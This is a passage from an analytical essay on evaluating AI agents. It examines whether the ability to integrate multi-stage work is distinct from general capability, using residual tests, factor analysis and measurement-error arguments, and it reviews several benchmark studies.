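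This supports treating model and scaffold as separate influences, but the test isn't very sensitive. Much of the accuracy comes from accounting for which tasks are hard. In a related test, adding the two abilities scored 0.939, while using only the larger scored 0.937. A few models that worked unusually well in one scaffold would barely have changed the result. Ge and colleagues also warn that the two abilities may stop being independent as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds, and a GPT model running in Codex may be an example.

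Even if their equation were exactly right, the residual could change with the scaffold. Suppose an agent passes each of four stages 80% of the time and completes 41% of whole projects, which matches the product of the stage rates. A better scaffold then adds 1 to the log-odds of passing each stage and of completing the whole project. Each stage now succeeds 92% of the time, which gives an expected success rate of 70%, but the agent completes only 65% of projects. The residual has gone from zero to a 5-point shortfall, although the scaffold improved the stages and the whole project equally in log-odds.

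The only direct evidence about the residual comes from the chains of software bugs that Jin and colleagues studied. The direction of the shortfall was fairly consistent across three versions of a scaffold, but those versions differed mainly in how they handled long transcripts and who did the editing. Moving from one company's scaffold to another's is a much larger change.

### Different ways of dividing the project

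Peng and colleagues propose a sign test in which the evaluator must choose the divisions and checkpoint rules in advance and report the whole range of residuals if the sign changes across those choices. They count a sign change as a result too, because it means the data support no firm conclusion about a shortfall.

In the four-stage study from earlier, the agent completed 35% of its full runs, and the product of the four component scores gave a log residual of 0.45. Merging the last two stages lowered it to 0.36. Suppose the evaluator also starts each stage test from the agent's own correct earlier work, and the expected success rate falls to 33%, which makes the log residual −0.06. The evaluator would have to report a range from −0.06 to 0.45 and could not claim that the agent falls short of its expected success rate.

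The criterion is demanding only if the chosen protocols differ substantially. Merging stages usually moves the residual towards zero without reversing its sign, so coarser and finer divisions will tend to give the same sign. Changing the starting states or the amount of information in the checkpoints is a harder test.

Estimates can also agree by chance. If the true residual were zero and three estimates were independent, all three would have the same sign a quarter of the time. In practice it would happen more often, because the evaluator compares every prediction with the same full runs, and an unlucky set of full runs makes all the residuals larger. The criterion therefore needs to be used with confidence intervals.

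A stable sign also doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. One agent might fall short by 20 points under one division and 5 under another, while a second agent falls short by 10 and 12. Both would pass the test, but the evaluator couldn't tell which integrates its work better.

OracleLadder comes closest to a published test. It compared two sets of milestones, and many of the gaps disappeared. A similar test on research projects would require repeating only the stage tests for each way of dividing the project. The same full runs could be reused because they don't depend on how the evaluator divides it.

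## Is integration ability distinct from general capability?

Even a residual that stays the same size across tasks and scaffolds could be a by-product of general capability, because stronger models may lose less on long projects. Integration ability would be distinct only if models of equal general capability consistently differed in it. Researchers look for such differences with factor analysis, which psychologists developed to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

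### Factors and loadings

A factor analysis starts from a table of scores with one row per model and one column per test. It looks for a small number of unobserved factors that would produce the correlations between the columns. With one factor, and with every score converted to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the equation for a test is

score = λ × G + specific part

G is the model's general capability. The loading λ is the correlation between the test and G. The specific part contains everything the test doesn't share with the others, including random error. If two tests each have a loading of 0.8, G explains 64% of the variance in each (0.8²), and the tests should correlate at 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8).

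Testing for integration ability requires a second factor, I, that affects only whole tasks:

component score = λ × G + specific part

end-to-end score = λ × G + γ × I + specific part

If integration ability adds nothing to general capability, γ is zero. If instead all tests load 0.8 on G and the whole-task tests also load 0.4 on I, the whole-task tests will correlate at 0.80 with each other (0.8² + 0.4²) but only at 0.64 with the component tests (0.8²). The difference of 0.16 is the evidence for a second factor.

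In these equations, I doesn't correlate with G, so it covers only the part of integration ability that general capability can't predict. If integration ability correlated at 0.9 with general capability, I would account for only 19% of its variance. The ability would still be real, but measuring it would add little to a forecast that already used general capability.

### Evidence for one dominant factor

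*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. A comparison with random data did not support a second factor.

Two of the ten benchmarks test agents. Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks on a command line, had a loading of 0.83, and τ-Bench, which simulates customer service, had a loading of 0.82. Scores on these benchmarks therefore largely track scores on ordinary question-answering tests. However, about 30% of the variance in each agent benchmark is specific to that benchmark, compared with 11% for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. This specific variance could include integration ability, random error, or practice with a command line.

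In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one component explained 90% of the variance across 19 models and five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. This is higher than the 75%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Krakauer used principal component analysis, a related method that doesn't separate shared from specific variance. In human test results, a single component typically explains 40% to 60%.

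The figure for language models may be so high partly because the models aren't independent subjects. Developers design each release to improve on the last, train on overlapping data and optimise for known benchmarks. Krakauer points out that tests will correlate highly in a sample that mixes early models that are bad at everything with late models that are good at everything. The first factor may then reflect release dates as much as any shared mechanism. Krakauer also distinguishes a statistical regularity in test scores from a single capacity that causes it, and these analyses establish only the regularity.

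The first component may also explain less of the variance in newer models. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variance among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. Krakauer sees this as a sign of specialisation. However, the later group contains only four models, which can differ along at most three dimensions, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random.

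### Studies that find several factors

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors, including long-document comprehension, instruction following and graduate-level reasoning. They chose the number of factors using two conventional rules, one for the minimum size of a factor and one for the total variance explained, and don't claim that eight is the only correct number.

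Finding eight factors can be consistent with finding one dominant factor, because factors can be rotated without changing how well they fit the data. Suppose six tests all have a loading of 0.8 on a general factor, while three have +0.3 and three have −0.3 on a second. Rotating the factors can give the first three tests loadings of 0.78 and 0.35, and the other three 0.35 and 0.78. The first solution looks like general capability with a minor contrast between the two groups of tests, and the second looks like two separate skills, but both fit the scores equally well.

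Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor may mostly reflect model size, because factor models ignore the number of parameters even though it strongly predicts performance. In Kearns's alternative model, size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence benchmark scores, with allowance for measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard of open models, this model fitted better for its complexity and no longer contained the dominant factor. It also predicted held-out tests more accurately than a method based on scaling laws, the formulas that relate performance to size.

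If Kearns is right, a factor that remains after removing general capability could be integration or any other ability that varies between models of the same size.

None of these sets of tests could have revealed an integration factor, because that requires both whole tasks and separate tests of the stages in those tasks. In a set that has only component tests, I affects no score. If every test is a whole task, I and G raise the same scores and the analysis can't separate them. A mixture of unrelated tests doesn't help much. If Terminal-Bench and τ-Bench correlated more strongly than their general loadings imply, the reason might be tool use, which both require and a science quiz does not, rather than integration.

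### Predicting agents' scores from short questions

If integration were a large and separate ability, short questions should predict agents' scores poorly. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) used short questions to predict the scores of 14 models on four agent benchmarks. One of these, GAIA, tests web research and other assistant work, and the other three test software engineering. For each agent benchmark, the researchers searched almost 60,000 questions from 19 cheaper benchmarks and selected the 100 whose results best tracked the models' scores on it. They then fitted a regression. To predict each model's score, they selected the questions and fitted the equation using only the other 13 models.

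| Agent benchmark | Average error in points | Correlation with actual scores | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.78 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.61 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.80 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.78 | 90% |

The average error of 3.8 points is small for a test that costs less than 1% as much as running the agents, but the error can also be small because the models had similar scores. SWE-bench Verified has the smallest error but also the weakest correlation, 0.61, which accounts for 37% of the variance between models. The correlations for the other three benchmarks account for 61% to 64%.

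Some of the remainder is noise. Bjarnason and colleagues found that coding agents' scores on 500 tasks typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across identical runs. If the prediction errors on SWE-bench Verified follow a normal distribution, noise of that size would account for about a third of their variance. Fitting the regression to only 13 models must account for some more. When Song and colleagues left out a resampling step that makes the regression less sensitive to noise, the rank correlation for this benchmark dropped from 0.67 to 0.39.

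The selected questions are also not components of the agent tasks. Of the 100 questions selected for SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair code from written descriptions, 65 test image understanding. The researchers explain that these questions separate leading models especially well, so the selected questions seem to be good markers of general capability.

*PACE* makes a very large, wholly separate integration factor less likely, at least for the 14 models studied, which all ran in the same scaffold. It can't rule out a separate integration ability that rises with general capability across those models. The short questions would predict such an ability well for these models, but not for a model that had one without the other. The researchers warn that errors may grow for models unlike those in their sample.

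### Separately tested reasoning in AI scientists

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the equations above because it measured abilities outside the tasks. The team ran research agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains, from simulating molecules to identifying ions in a solution. They also wrote short questions on the knowledge and reasoning each domain requires, and gave them to the models separately.

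Their analysis has two stages. The first estimates a model's ability θ from its answers:

log-odds of a correct answer = a × (θ − b)

where b is the difficulty of the question and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The second stage uses the resulting knowledge and reasoning abilities to predict success in the agent runs:

log-odds of success = intercept + k × knowledge + r × reasoning + effects of scaffold, tool descriptions, task type and individual task

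The intercept and the slopes k and r can differ for each of 16 combinations of domain and scope (the breadth of the problem). Reasoning accounted for 41.4% of the variance that the equation explains, domain and scope for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. An appendix gives 45.2% for knowledge and reasoning together.

The result seems to leave little for integration ability to explain, but the researchers tested only three models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B. For each combination of domain and scope, the equation has three adjustable numbers (an intercept and two slopes) to fit three models, so it can match almost any pattern of average scores. If one model were bad at combining stages, the slopes could be fitted to its low scores, and the researchers would attribute its failures to knowledge or reasoning.

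The leftover terms can't reveal an integration factor either, because they belong to individual tasks and to domain and scope. The difference between whole tasks and subtasks is a single number that all three models share, so the equation has no term for a model that does unusually badly on whole tasks. The researchers compared eight versions of the equation by how well each predicted left-out results, but none contained such a term, and the left-out results came from the same three models.

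The published averages differ in ways the equation doesn't show. In one domain, agents had to build a machine-learning system that predicts a property of materials. The table shows their average scores in the study's two scaffolds, structured tool calling, in which the agent issues commands in a fixed format, and ReAct, in which it writes its reasoning and commands as one text.

| Model | Tool calling, subtasks | Tool calling, whole task | ReAct, subtasks | ReAct, whole task |
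|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 100% | 93% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 53% | 40% | 73% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98% | 80% | 55% | 0% |

With tool calling, the three models have nearly identical subtask scores but very different whole-task scores, as we would expect if the models differed in integration ability. But with ReAct, GPT-4o did much better on whole tasks than on subtasks, so its apparent weakness at integration depends on the scaffold. Each subtask uses the output of the one before, so the subtask scores don't measure each component in isolation. The whole-task scores are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each comes from only about 15 runs.

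The table also shows that the scaffold can matter a lot for an individual model, even though its share is only 1.5%. Switching from ReAct to tool calling raised GPT-OSS-120B's whole-task score from 0% to 80% on this task, and from 0% to 100% on a task about building catalyst surfaces. The equation behind the 1.5% figure, like the one Ge and colleagues used, has no term for a model that suits one scaffold especially well.

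### How measurement error can imitate a new factor

Even with many models and paired tests, an evaluator could find an integration factor that doesn't exist. Suppose end-to-end scores depend on general capability alone, without any error, while component scores have a reliability of 0.8, so that 80% of their variance reflects G and 20% is error:

component score = 0.89 × G + 0.45 × error

The numbers are the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2. A regression of end-to-end scores on component scores will have a slope of 0.89, which gives

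expected score = 0.8 × G + 0.4 × error

The observed score is simply G, so the residual, expected minus observed, is

residual = −0.2 × G + 0.4 × error

This residual has a standard deviation of 0.45 and a correlation of −0.45 with general capability. Noise in the component scores pulls the regression's predictions towards the average, so it underestimates strong models and overestimates weak ones. As a result, strong models seem to integrate their work well and weak models seem to integrate it badly.

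If the reliability is r, the size of the correlation is √(1 − r), which is still 0.32 at a reliability of 0.9 and 0.22 at 0.95. More runs would not remove the problem entirely, because a stage test may also require some skill that the whole tasks don't.

The residuals can then correlate across tasks. Suppose there are five families of whole tasks, whose scores have a reliability of 0.8 and depend only on general capability. If the evaluator predicts all of these scores from the same component tests, the residuals from any two families will correlate at 0.44. The first principal component of the residuals would explain 56% of their variance, and the evaluator might well call it integration ability.

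There are two partial remedies. The evaluator can correct the regression slope for measurement error by dividing it by the reliability of the component scores, or can predict each family from its own component tests, with independent errors. The table shows the correlation that remains between residuals from two families:

| | Same component tests for both families | Separate component tests |
|---|---|---|
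| Ordinary regression | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Slope corrected for error | 0.50 | 0 |

Correcting the slope removes general capability from the residuals, but they still share the errors in the component scores, so the correlation between them rises slightly. Removing that correlation requires both remedies together. The banking study by Guo and colleagues used neither remedy.

The product baseline doesn't need a regression, but its residuals can still depend on general capability if the evaluator states them in percentage points. A weak agent's predicted score is already low, so the agent can't fall many points below it.

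### A creativity factor as a template

Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *AGC-Bench*, asked the same question about creativity. They tested 83 models on 67 sets of text tasks and grouped the scores into six domains, such as brainstorming, storytelling and humour. One factor explained 81.5% of the variance between models, with loadings of 0.87 to 0.94. The factor also appeared when they analysed scores from fixed formulas and from AI judges separately, so it didn't come from one grading method. A study of integration could usefully include the same check.

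To test whether the factor was more than reasoning ability, the researchers gave the models 500 letter-string puzzles. In each, a model must work out the rule that changes one string into another, often in a scrambled alphabet that makes memorised patterns useless. The researchers used the puzzle scores to predict each domain score, subtracted the prediction and repeated the factor analysis on what was left. One factor still explained 76.8% of the variance, so they concluded that creativity is more than fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

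Subtracting the puzzle scores lowers the share of variance the factor explains from 81.5% to 76.8%, which is about what one would expect even if the factor were only general capability. The puzzles correlate at only 0.53 with the overall creativity score, so they capture little of what the six domains share. If the domains have a single factor in common, subtracting a test with that correlation should leave the factor explaining about 76% of the variance, whatever that factor is. The result therefore can't distinguish creativity from general capability.

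Subtracting a broader measure than the puzzles would have been a harder test. The creativity score has a rank correlation of 0.77 with an index of general intelligence that combines benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding. Beaty and colleagues preferred the puzzles because the index mixes several abilities and so measures fluid reasoning poorly, but that mixture makes it a better stand-in for general capability. By the same calculation, subtracting a measure with a correlation of 0.77 would still leave a single factor explaining about 66% of the variance. To remove general capability properly, an evaluator needs several measures of it and a correction for measurement error.

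If an ability is distinct, measures of it should also correlate more with each other than with measures of something else. The researchers ranked the models on a second creativity test, made up of five tasks that people had also completed. This ranking correlated at 0.56 with the main one, which is lower than the main ranking's correlation with general intelligence. One model rose from 69th place to 3rd, and another fell from 14th to 80th. Residuals from two sets of research projects would need to agree more closely than this to support a claim about a separate ability.

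*AGC-Bench* also reports experiments in which telling models to be creative instead of effective raised their scores on the human-matched tasks by about 1.4 standard deviations of the change between conditions. Turning on extended reasoning, in a different group of models, raised scores by 0.34. To test integration, the evaluator could make a change that should affect only the links between stages, such as having the agent check that each output file fits the next program. If integration is a bottleneck, whole-task success should rise by more than the change in component scores predicts.

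### What a sufficient test would need

To settle the question, a test needs at least three families of whole tasks. With one family, an integration factor can't be distinguished from whatever is specific to that family. Two families give only one excess correlation, which can't determine two loadings. Three families give three correlations, which is enough to estimate three loadings. Ideally, the families would have little in common except the need to combine stages, as with data analysis, software repair and chemistry. Otherwise the extra factor could be a shared skill such as coding.

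Each family needs two independent sets of component tests, with different examples of each stage, different checkpoints and preferably different graders. If the two sets are equally good, the correlation between them estimates the reliability of each. The evaluator needs that estimate to correct for measurement error. Repeating everything in a second scaffold would show whether a pattern like GPT-4o's comes from the model itself or only from its pairing with one scaffold.

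The hardest requirement to meet is the number of models. In the earlier example, whole-task scores from two task families correlated at 0.80 if there was an integration factor and at 0.64 if there wasn't. With one pair of task families, an evaluator would need about 70 independent models to detect that difference 80% of the time, even if they already knew that the correlation without the factor was 0.64. If the loading on integration were 0.3 instead of 0.4, they would need about 270. More task families would reduce these numbers, but related models would increase them, because ten versions from one developer provide less information than ten unrelated models.

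Such a study would be expensive but possible. Song and colleagues estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost $0.38 to $1.89 per task on the four agent benchmarks. At those prices, running 70 models on 100 tasks in each of five families would cost between $13,000 and $66,000, not counting component tests. Full research projects would cost considerably more, and someone would have to build them and their checkpoints.

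The evaluator would fit one equation with general capability alone and another that adds an integration factor. A third should replace integration with a rival factor, such as skill with long documents, that affects both the components and the whole tasks. An extra factor always improves the fit to the data used to estimate it, so the equations must be compared on AI models left out of the fitting. Holding out all of one developer's models at a time would be a stricter test than holding out single models, because similar models from the same developer could otherwise make the held-out model's results easier to predict.

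The most useful test is whether integration ability helps predict scores on new whole tasks. The evaluator estimates each held-out model's integration ability from four task families, then uses it to predict end-to-end scores in a fifth, alongside general capability and the fifth family's own component scores. If end-to-end scores load 0.8 on general capability and 0.4 on integration, knowing general capability exactly would leave a typical error of 0.60 standard deviations, and knowing both factors exactly would reduce it to 0.45. The real gain would be smaller, because the evaluator has to estimate both factors and the component scores may already contain some of this information. If there were no gain, a forecaster would have no reason to measure the residual, even if the extra factor were statistically significant.
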